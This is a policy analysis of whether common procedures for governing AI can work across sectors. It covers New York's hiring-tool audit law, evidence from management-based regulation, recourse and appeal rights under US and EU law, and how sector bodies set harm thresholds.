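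These results suggest that very different agencies can use one list of steps, though many do so late or incompletely. They have much more trouble agreeing on when the list applies. Deciding this requires a view of which effects on people are serious, so agencies need a harm criterion before they can begin a common procedure. None of these reports compares errors or complaints before and after an agency complied.

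### An audit with no pass mark

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, standardises a narrower procedure for automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

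For a tool that selects candidates, the law requires the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) mark, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish the figure and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a published ratio of 0.75 could help an applicant who sues.

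This gives employers with bad results a reason to conclude that the law does not cover them, and the city's rules make that fairly easy. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool is covered, and in general the law covers it only if they rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions from other factors.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some had no relevant tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The title refers to the fact that an outsider cannot distinguish these cases from violations.

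The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) shows that the city had difficulty identifying non-compliance too. The responsible department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75% of them. Few applicants would know that a tool had scored them, so relying on complaints is a poor way to find this kind of harm.

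Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer. Wright and colleagues found that few employers publish audits, and those that do probably have the least to hide, which makes changes in fairness difficult to measure.

### Measured effects outside AI

Better measurements exist for management-based regulation, which makes firms plan for their own risks. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, though firms generally did not have to carry out the plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare changes in toxic releases in states with and without these rules.

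Planning rules were associated with chemical releases nearly 30% lower than would otherwise be expected, and plants subject to them were more likely to change their production to pollute less. The effect lasted about six years and then faded, perhaps because plants had by then made the cheap improvements. This is the best evidence that requiring plants to plan can work even when the rules don't require results. However, plants reported these quantities themselves, and they did not have to report a chemical if they used less than a threshold amount of it. In a later paper on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that plants dropping below the thresholds could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in reported releases there.

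There is also evidence from food safety, though the effect of planning is harder to isolate there. From 1998, a US rule required meat and poultry plants to write plans for controlling contamination. Government tests found salmonella on about 20% of chicken carcasses before the rule and about 10% in the first years afterwards. But the rule also set limits for salmonella and introduced government testing, so the plans may not explain the whole decline.

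The improvement did not last either. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the Department of Agriculture could not close a plant merely for failing the salmonella tests, and by 2005 the rate for chicken had risen to about 16%. The department then concentrated its testing on the worst plants and began publishing their names, and the rate fell to about 7% by 2009. The department did not design these tests to measure national trends, and other things changed over the same period. Still, plants had written plans throughout, so the plans alone cannot explain why contamination rose and then fell.

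A rule for juice makers similarly required them to plan for and control hazards and to reduce the most relevant germ at least 100,000-fold. In *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) estimated that the rule prevented several hundred illnesses a year. Again, the estimate covers the whole rule rather than the planning part alone.

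Surgical checklists show that a procedure's effect can depend heavily on how an organisation adopts it. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly whether they used such a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported very high compliance.

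Ontario's hospitals started with lower death rates, which left less room for improvement, and the comparison covered only three months before and three months after adoption. But the original eight hospitals had volunteered, and they received training and local leadership that a reporting requirement does not provide. A record of a completed checklist does not show whether staff talked to each other as they went through it.

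Environmental impact assessment is the clearest example of a duty only to study. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must study a project's significant environmental effects before approving it, but may approve it whatever the study finds. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Final environmental impact statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, and the process took about four and a half years on average. Congress introduced page limits and deadlines in 2023.

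The cost is much better documented than the benefit, because researchers rarely know what an agency would have built without the study. *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (Karkkainen, 2002) describes one way the Act may help. Agencies often modify a project so that its expected effects are too small to require a full statement. This could protect a wetland more effectively than a full statement on the original project would. But agencies seldom check afterwards whether the modification worked, so it could also be a way to avoid scrutiny. Similarly, an agency that reclassifies its AI may have limited what the system does or only changed the label.

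### The box-ticking criticism

Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. For example, a clinic's signed monthly review of its triage aid could satisfy an auditor who checks signatures, even if no doctor had reread a difficult case. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed in a similar way.

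Lauren Edelman's research on American employers explains how such procedures can gain legal weight. Civil rights law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance offices. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to these structures, often without asking whether they worked. A presumption of conformity makes similar deference part of the law from the start. This is less worrying for a narrow standard such as EN 18286, which covers management duties, than it would be for one that covered accuracy or discrimination.

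Ben Green makes a related criticism of human oversight, which is part of almost every common procedure for AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift the blame for errors to the people who failed to catch them.

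Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Reviewers who are swayed this easily provide little protection, though a laboratory task with planted errors may exaggerate the problem.

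People can also reject good advice, as the clinicians in the Kenyan trial may sometimes have done. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They did better than people alone, though, and the results varied with the task. Even if every sector requires "human oversight", its effect could therefore range from useful to harmful.

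Green would add a different kind of procedure, in which an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and contest that case. For a triage aid, a simulation with planted errors would be a sufficient experiment. The VA's emphasis on user responsibility would not meet this requirement without evidence about how its clinicians actually check drafts.

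Employment research also supports the reply that design matters. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a person or committee responsible for progress did more, and training worked better where someone had that responsibility. All these measures might look equally good in a compliance file. M-25-21 requires a named official to accept the risk, which is a much smaller job than reducing it.

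### What the effective procedures had

The procedures with the best results had an outcome that people outside the organisation could see. For example, factories reported their chemical releases to a public register, and government inspectors tested chickens. Firms could still write useless plans, but people were more likely to detect this from the figures. New York's law also makes a number public, but employers first decide whether the law applies to them. A state that requires pollution planning can use the amount of a chemical to decide which factories must comply, which leaves less room for interpretation than terms like "substantially assist" or "principal basis".

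Consequences also matter, and the salmonella figures suggest that they have to last. M-25-21 looks strong here because an agency must stop using a non-compliant system, but the threat is weak if nobody outside the agency checks its classifications, and inspectors can examine only a few systems a year. Agencies also need staff to carry out the procedure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2026 that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support its AI. In October, it found workforce and coordination problems in the Defense Department's separate programme for responsible AI.

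No study has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. They still suggest that a common procedure will work better if each sector supplies a measurable outcome. The outcome was pounds of chemicals for factories and contaminated carcasses for slaughterhouses, but no single measure would cover both a triage aid and a hiring tool. A hospital could count urgent patients rated too low, and an employer could compare selection rates.

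At the time of the inspector's review, the VA had no label to show which clinical notes its AI chatbots had helped to write, and no specific way to report an AI-related error. It has since started work on a reporting system. Without a label as well, the VA would struggle to compare errors in AI-assisted notes with errors in other notes, or to learn whether stricter rules for the chatbots had made patients safer.

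## Can one recourse procedure serve every sector?

Internal reviews miss errors that the people affected could point out. Recourse lets those people challenge a decision, and it can also show an organisation where its AI system goes wrong. A full recourse procedure has six steps:

1. Notice: the person learns that AI played a part in the decision.
2. Reasons: they learn why it went against them.
3. Contest: they can object and add evidence.
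4. Review: someone with the power to change the decision looks at it again.
5. Remedy: the organisation corrects the decision or pays compensation.
6. Feedback: the organisation checks whether the same fault affected anyone else.

Suppose a screening tool rejects an applicant because it misread a part-time degree as an unfinished one. If the applicant receives notice and reasons, they can spot the mistake and send in the certificate. A recruiter with the authority to overrule the tool puts the application back on the shortlist. The employer then searches for other part-time students whom the tool rejected, because correcting one application doesn't correct the same mistake in others.

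Most of a recourse procedure could be much the same in every sector. A hospital, an employer and a shop all need a visible place to complain, a reviewer who can overrule the system and a record of what happened, which is roughly what M-25-21 requires of US agencies. Time limits, the burden of proof and the remedy are harder to standardise because they depend on the harm.

A rejected job applicant can wait two weeks for a review if the employer keeps the job open. A heart attack patient sent home by a triage aid cannot wait an hour, so recourse has to come before the decision takes effect, for example through a right to speak to a nurse. Sectors also differ in who loses when evidence is missing. An American credit bureau must delete a disputed entry that it cannot verify, whereas a patient's doctor usually has to show an insurer that a treatment is necessary. Remedies differ too. A platform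 can restore a deleted post within minutes, but an employer can rarely offer a job that somebody else now holds.

### Four existing arrangements

| Step | Refused credit, US | Refused health cover, US | Platform moderation, EU | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI | No general duty | No general federal duty | Yes, with the reasons | Yes, under a separate duty |
| Reasons | Specific main reasons | Reason for the denial | Facts and the rule applied | On request: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
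| Contest | Dispute errors in the credit report | Appeal to the insurer | Complain to the platform | Nothing |
| Review | Lender need not reconsider | Insurer, then often an outside reviewer | Platform staff, then an outside body | Nothing |
| Remedy | Corrected report; damages if the lender broke the law | Treatment approved or bill paid | Post or account restored, or reported post removed | Nothing |
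| Feedback | No duty to publish reversals | Many insurers publish reversal rates | Platforms publish reversals and error rates | Nothing |

American lenders generally have 30 days to answer a completed application. If they refuse, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the specific principal reasons, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. A lender that uses machine learning must therefore be able to name the factors that counted most. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. However, applicants have no general right to make the lender reconsider, and they cannot challenge the weight the model gave to their data.

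Health insurance has a fuller procedure. Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. A patient can appeal a refusal to the insurer and often then to an independent reviewer. Clear reasons for a refusal matter here because they expose bad rules. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, describes an insurer that refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, has no such limit in its own rules.

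The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Commission enforces against the largest platforms, covers all six steps. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Users can then go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Both the person who wrote a post and anyone who reported it can complain, so the procedure also serves people harmed when a platform wrongly decides not to act.

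The weak point is that platforms do not have to follow the outside body's decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* from one such body, User Rights, where two of them work. Complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act is much narrower. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* states that the deployer must give the explanation, using information that the provider has to supply. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that the right covers the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It does not cover a scanner's diagnostic software, which is high-risk as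 a product rather than as a listed use, or the retail chatbot.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 was due to apply in August 2026, but it may be of little use until the delayed high-risk duties begin, because providers do not yet have to give deployers the necessary information. An explanation can help someone bring a claim under another law, but Article 86 does not require anyone to reconsider a decision.

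### Rights that cross sectors

The EU has had a recourse right for every sector since 2018. Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

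Because of the word "solely", a triage aid whose suggestions a nurse considers is probably outside Article 22, even if the nurse accepts nearly all of them without much thought. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In 2025 the court added that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand, and cannot simply hand over a formula.

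The GDPR also sets one time limit for every sector. Organisations normally have a month to respond to a request, which is tolerable for a loan applicant but too slow to help a patient in an emergency department.

Colorado kept recourse but dropped much of the rest of a common procedure. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care and assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law, SB 26-189, removes both duties. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review as the remaining requirements.

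The new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, a wider test than "solely". It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so a person whose request for review goes unanswered cannot sue under it.

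The state published draft rules on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups wanted stronger rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because people also need to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. This seems right, but it is difficult to write into a rule for every sector, because an applicant can recognise that their degree was misread, while few patients could tell whether an insurer has misjudged their need for a scan.

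### How often people appeal and win

The best American figures come from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) and KFF, a health policy organisation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans within Medicare. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers only short nursing-facility stays after hospital under those plans. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment that patients had already received, under plans bought on the federal insurance marketplace.

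For platforms, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts complaints made to the companies, while Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts cases brought to one outside body.

| Decisions | Share contested | Share of contested decisions reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, refused authorisations, 2024 | 11.5% | 81%, fully or partly | KFF |
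| The same plans, nursing-facility stays, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | HHS OIG |
| Federal marketplace, refused bills, 2024 | Under 1% | About a third | KFF |
| Platforms, complaints to the company, first two years of the DSA | Probably under 2% | 30% | European Commission |
| Platforms, outside body, April 2025 to March 2026 | Unknown, but tiny | 59% of those it could examine | Appeals Centre Europe |

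The share of platform decisions that users contest is a rough estimate because the available counts cover different periods. Users contested 165 million decisions in two years, while kamanda's *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions* counts more than 10 billion decisions in six months. There is no comparable figure for credit because American lenders have no general appeal procedure.

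Reversal rates vary about as much within health insurance as they do between health insurance and content moderation. The hospital engineering society ASHE reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 43% of contested denials of inpatient rehabilitation, with rates at some insurers ranging from 14% to 86%. These insurance figures do not separate decisions made with AI from those made without it.

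The design of the procedure also affects how often refusals are reversed. Medicare Advantage insurers must automatically send any refusal they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers reversed 67% of contested refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace. Neither of the other two has this automatic step. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. The patients and treatments also differ across the three groups, so it is unknown how much of the gap outside review explains.

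Few people take the next step in an appeal when they have to start it themselves. Marketplace patients asked for an outside review of only about 4% of the refusals that their insurers had upheld. In a 2023 survey, 34% of marketplace enrollees knew they had a right to an outside review.

Appeals Centre Europe's 59% applies only to decisions in which the centre could examine the disputed content. In the other 72% of its decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Including those rulings, users won about 88% of the time. Default rulings sensibly put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, but they achieve little when the platform can ignore them. By March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but had been able to examine the content in fewer than 150. Its decisions took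 65 days on average, a long time for someone who earns a living from the account.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that an algorithm for predicting how much nursing care patients need had a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. It also alleged that about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how often refusals were wrong among the other 99.8% of patients.

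Let *a* be the share of decisions that people contest, *r* the share of those that reviewers reverse, and *u* the share of uncontested decisions that are wrong. If every reversal corrects a real mistake and reviewers miss none, then:

error rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Appeal statistics supply *a* and *r* but not *u*. For the nursing-facility refusals, *a* × *r* is about 17%, so the error rate could be anything from 17% to 99%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower than *r*. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or do not know that they can.

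Finding *u* requires examining decisions that nobody contested. The inspector general randomly sampled 250 authorisation refusals from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and, where necessary, physicians reviewed the eligible files. An estimated 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, patients contested 7.5% of refusals, and insurers reversed about 83% of those, according to KFF.

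Patients would therefore contest 75 of every 1,000 refusals and win about 62. If the sample is accurate, about 130 of the 1,000 refused requests met the rules. If all 62 successful appeals were among them, another 68 patients were wrongly refused and never appealed, which makes *u* about 7%. Appeals would miss over half of the errors, even though the reversal rate is more than six times the overall error rate.

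This calculation is approximate because the sample and the appeal figures cover different insurers and periods, and because an insurer may reverse a reasonable refusal when the doctor later sends better records. Medicare's guidance was also too vague for the inspector general to tell whether some of the refusals broke its rules. The sample contained only refusals, and people don't appeal decisions in their favour, so appeals would not reveal a triage aid that rates too many healthy people as urgent.

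### Harms that individual recourse misses

An appeal cannot help a patient who dies after a triage aid underrates their symptoms. The family may receive compensation, but only testing, monitoring or a check before the decision took effect could have prevented the death.

Other harms are too small for most people to pursue. If a retailer's chatbot misstates the refund terms and costs 50,000 customers €8 each, the total is €400,000, but hardly anyone will take the time to complain about €8. People also cannot contest harms they don't know about. A rejected job applicant does not know how the screening tool scored the other applicants, and someone who was never shown the job ad by an advertising system does not know that a decision was made.

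Collective complaints can deal with harm spread thinly across many people. In the EU, approved organisations can sue on behalf of many consumers to stop a practice or obtain compensation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the article that extends this system to breaches of the AI Act among those that have applied since 27 July 2026. The system should suit the refund case, although finding each customer may cost nearly as much as they get back. It probably does not help job applicants, because it protects people as consumers.

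Group claims can also force an organisation to act on feedback it has ignored. In Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, the government averaged people's annual income to claim back welfare payments. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government neither appealed nor changed its method, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. A class action finally produced a settlement worth more than A$1 billion, years after the first ruling. Group claims still require somebody to suspect the harm first.

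A regulator can look for harm that nobody has reported. When the inspector general asked an insurer about one unpaid $108 physical therapy bill, the insurer found a programming fault that may have affected 163 other payment requests. An inspector could also send matched applications through a hiring tool, or sample a chatbot's conversations. Regulators can check the recourse procedure itself, too. Under the DSA, a platform with a poor appeal system risks a fine of up to 6% of its global revenue (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026).

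Such reviews are slow and help only if someone acts on them. The inspector general published the results of the 2019 sample in April 2022, and by then Medicare's administrators had still not carried out recommendations from a 2018 report. A sample of 250 is also too small to reveal much about a rare condition or a small ethnic group. The reviewers could call a refusal wrong only because Medicare has written coverage rules. An inspector who sampled rejected job applications or chatbot answers would often have no such rules to compare them with.

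## Can sector bodies write adequate harm criteria?

Supporters of a common procedure would have sector bodies write the criteria that inspectors use to judge a decision wrong. Sector bodies are the regulators, professional associations and standards committees of one industry. Their criteria are adequate if they are testable and someone can realistically gather the evidence. Several sectors have decades of experience writing such criteria, but they use very different methods.

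### How four sectors define acceptable harm

Aviation has the best-known numerical criteria. Under certification guidance for large passenger aeroplanes, a system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Less serious failures may be more frequent, up to once in 10 million flight hours for "hazardous" failures and once in 100,000 for "major" ones.

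European guidance explains where the billion came from. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them involved the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all the systems together could cause one serious accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and shared the allowance equally:

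10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The accident rate came from records, but the figure of 100 was an arbitrary assumption, and accepting the past rate was a judgement about tolerable harm. For the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, American guidance has allowed a catastrophic failure rate a thousand times as high, partly because a stricter limit would discourage owners from fitting useful safety equipment.

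For software errors, aviation uses levels instead of these numbers. Engineers give each piece of software a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to. The standard DO-178C sets more objectives for higher levels, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. As with safety integrity levels, a lower tolerance for harm leads to a longer procedure.

Sector bodies can set testable limits for common errors much more easily than for rare disasters, because rarer failures take more testing to rule out. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below a limit, a tester therefore needs about 3 ÷ limit hours without a failure. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A clinic needs only about 60 urgent cases without a miss to be 95% confident that its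 triage aid misses fewer than 5% of urgent patients.

Medical-device makers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management. A manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, compares the results with its acceptability criteria, reduces the risks that exceed them, and keeps checking the risks after sale. The standard does not state how much risk is acceptable, so top management must set a policy for deriving the criteria, taking into account the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns.

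Two makers of triage aids could both follow ISO 14971 even if one tolerated ten times as many missed emergencies as the other. EU device law allows less variation because it requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. But assessors can still disagree about what is possible.

Regulators sometimes set numerical thresholds for a single product. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. In the main trial, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had to show sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, and the system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Those thresholds may suit a slowly developing disease for which patients return for screening, but they would be alarmingly low for a tool that assesses chest pain.

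American bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk set procedures but no tolerable error rate. The regulators expected banks to list their models, check the reasoning behind each one, compare its predictions with outcomes and have independent staff challenge it. The guidance described harm mainly as the bank's own financial losses, bad decisions and damaged reputation. A lending model that wrongly refused good applicants could therefore pass review if borrowers repaid the loans it approved. Fair-lending law covers some of those applicants, but the example shows that a sector's criteria may protect the sector rather than the people it serves.

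Bank supervisors set a numerical test for trading models, whose estimates can be checked against results every day. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a model had to estimate a daily loss that the bank would exceed on only 1 day in 100, or about 2.5 times in 250 trading days. Supervisors accepted up to four such days in that period, raised the bank's capital requirement for five to nine, and presumed that the model was faulty at ten or more. They did not presume a fault at five because an accurate model would have five or more such days about 11% of the time.

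American employment law has the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer may then have to show that the selection method is related to the job. A rate below the threshold therefore triggers further procedure but does not settle whether the hiring was lawful. Dan Biddle's handbook on adverse impact traces the 80% figure to a Californian panel in the early 1970s, which chose it as a compromise between 70% and 90%.

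The rule is easy to apply but can mislead. An employer that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.6, which could easily be chance. One that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9, though chance is a very unlikely explanation. The agencies' guidelines allow for both situations, so an assessor still has to use judgement. The result also depends on whether the assessor compares selections or rejections. If an employer rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, the selection ratio is about 0.92, although it rejects women five times as often.

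A criterion also needs someone to enforce it. In April 2025, the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects rather than intent, though applicants could still sue on their own.

### What sector bodies have written for AI

Under the principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the annual risk of death to a member of the public from accidents at a nuclear site should not exceed 1 in 10,000, and the objective is 1 in a million. The regulator has no equivalent for AI yet. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which it commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, aimed to characterise AI systems and a framework for evaluating them, develop ways of building confidence in them, and plan a route to regulation, but setting a limit on AI failures was not one of its objectives.

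Adelard explains why such a limit would be hard to use. AI applications often lack a specification of expected behaviour, and engineers cannot easily see how a model reaches its outputs, so failures are difficult to define. The consultancy recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component. It also considers assurance probably infeasible in most cases for systems that keep learning in operation, because someone would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. A regulator could turn that judgement into a usable criterion by barring such systems from safety roles, which would not require choosing a failure rate.

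Several of the knowledge gaps Adelard identifies concern the wider AI industry, not just nuclear power, which supports leaving test methods to a common layer.

Other sector bodies have also mostly written procedure:

| Body | Document | What it does about limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, November 2025 | Procedure for assurance, human factors and ethics; no new failure rate |
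| SAE and EUROCAE, a joint aviation group | Planned standard ARP6983/ED-324 | A process for developing and certifying machine learning components |
| ISO | ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, 2024 | Steps for requirements, data and testing; developers derive their own targets |
| International Medical Device Regulators Forum | Principles of good machine learning practice, 2025 | Ten principles, with no thresholds |
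| FDA | Guidance on planned changes to AI devices, 2024 | The manufacturer proposes limits for each change and the FDA reviews them |
| National Association of Insurance Commissioners, US | Model bulletin, 2023 | A written programme for governing AI; no tolerable error rate or gap between groups |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, US | Guidance for hospitals, 2025 | Seven elements, including governance, monitoring and bias assessment; no thresholds |

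Automated driving comes closest to having a common threshold for AI. A 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, but gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure, based on existing accident data. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving eight hours a day would need just over a year, so a company could obtain direct evidence only after putting many vehicles on the road.

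Colorado's insurance regulator also tried to set a numerical threshold. A 2023 draft on life insurance would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and locations, then investigate further if approval rates differed between racial groups by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. The governance rule it adopted that year contained no such threshold.

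Colorado's draft and the four-fifths rule would also have given different results for the same harm. Approval rates of 90% and 85% give a ratio of 0.94, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the 5-point gap could have triggered an investigation under the draft. Rates of 10% and 6% fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.6, but the gap is only 4 points. Either measure can be reasonable. An insurer that accepts most applicants and an employer that rejects most of them may well need different ones, which is an argument for letting sectors choose.

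Sector bodies may lack thresholds because they have too little data. Aviation had decades of accident records before it derived its billion-hour figure, while most sectors have only a few years of experience with modern AI. Procedures that make companies record failures could supply the data for later limits. But sector bodies may also avoid numbers because their members disagree, or because a number would make it obvious which products fail, and more data would not solve either problem.

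### Delay and capacity

The best evidence on capacity comes from the European cross-sector committee rather than from sector bodies. The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards and then a revised deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft of the standard closest in purpose to ISO 14971, did not go out for comment until May 2026.

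The European Commission reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in their requirements, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated disputes among the experts over working methods, participation and governance. Single-sector committees might agree faster, but they would draw on some of the same scarce experts and could not finish a sector profile until they knew what the common standards contained.

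Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The sample included organisations in healthcare, finance, manufacturing and mobility. The researchers concluded that organisations would have about six months to implement the standards but needed at least 12. They also reported double regulation, high annual costs and an imbalance of influence in the committees, in which small companies often lack the resources to take part.

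These findings are useful evidence of what AI companies find difficult, but 23 interviews cannot show how common each difficulty is. The researchers also had interests in the outcome. Kilian ran an AI testing company, where Ebel also worked, and sat on the board of the German AI Association. Jäck worked for an institute connected to the investment firm General Catalyst. Their interviewees would benefit from later deadlines and cheaper compliance.

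The estimate of implementation time seems plausible, though. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy site, gives 6 to 12 months as a realistic period for just one standard. The EU has since postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027. Companies would have a full year before then only if the remaining standards were ready by early December 2026, and in late October only the quality management standard was out. Sector profiles would take up more of that time.

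### Has industry captured the committees?

Critics often allege capture, meaning that a committee writes rules to suit the companies that must follow them. They usually cite headcounts, but the available counts conflict. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the European AI committee, of whom 55% came from companies (54) or consultancies (24) and 9% from civil society (Euronews, 2025). But according to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire.

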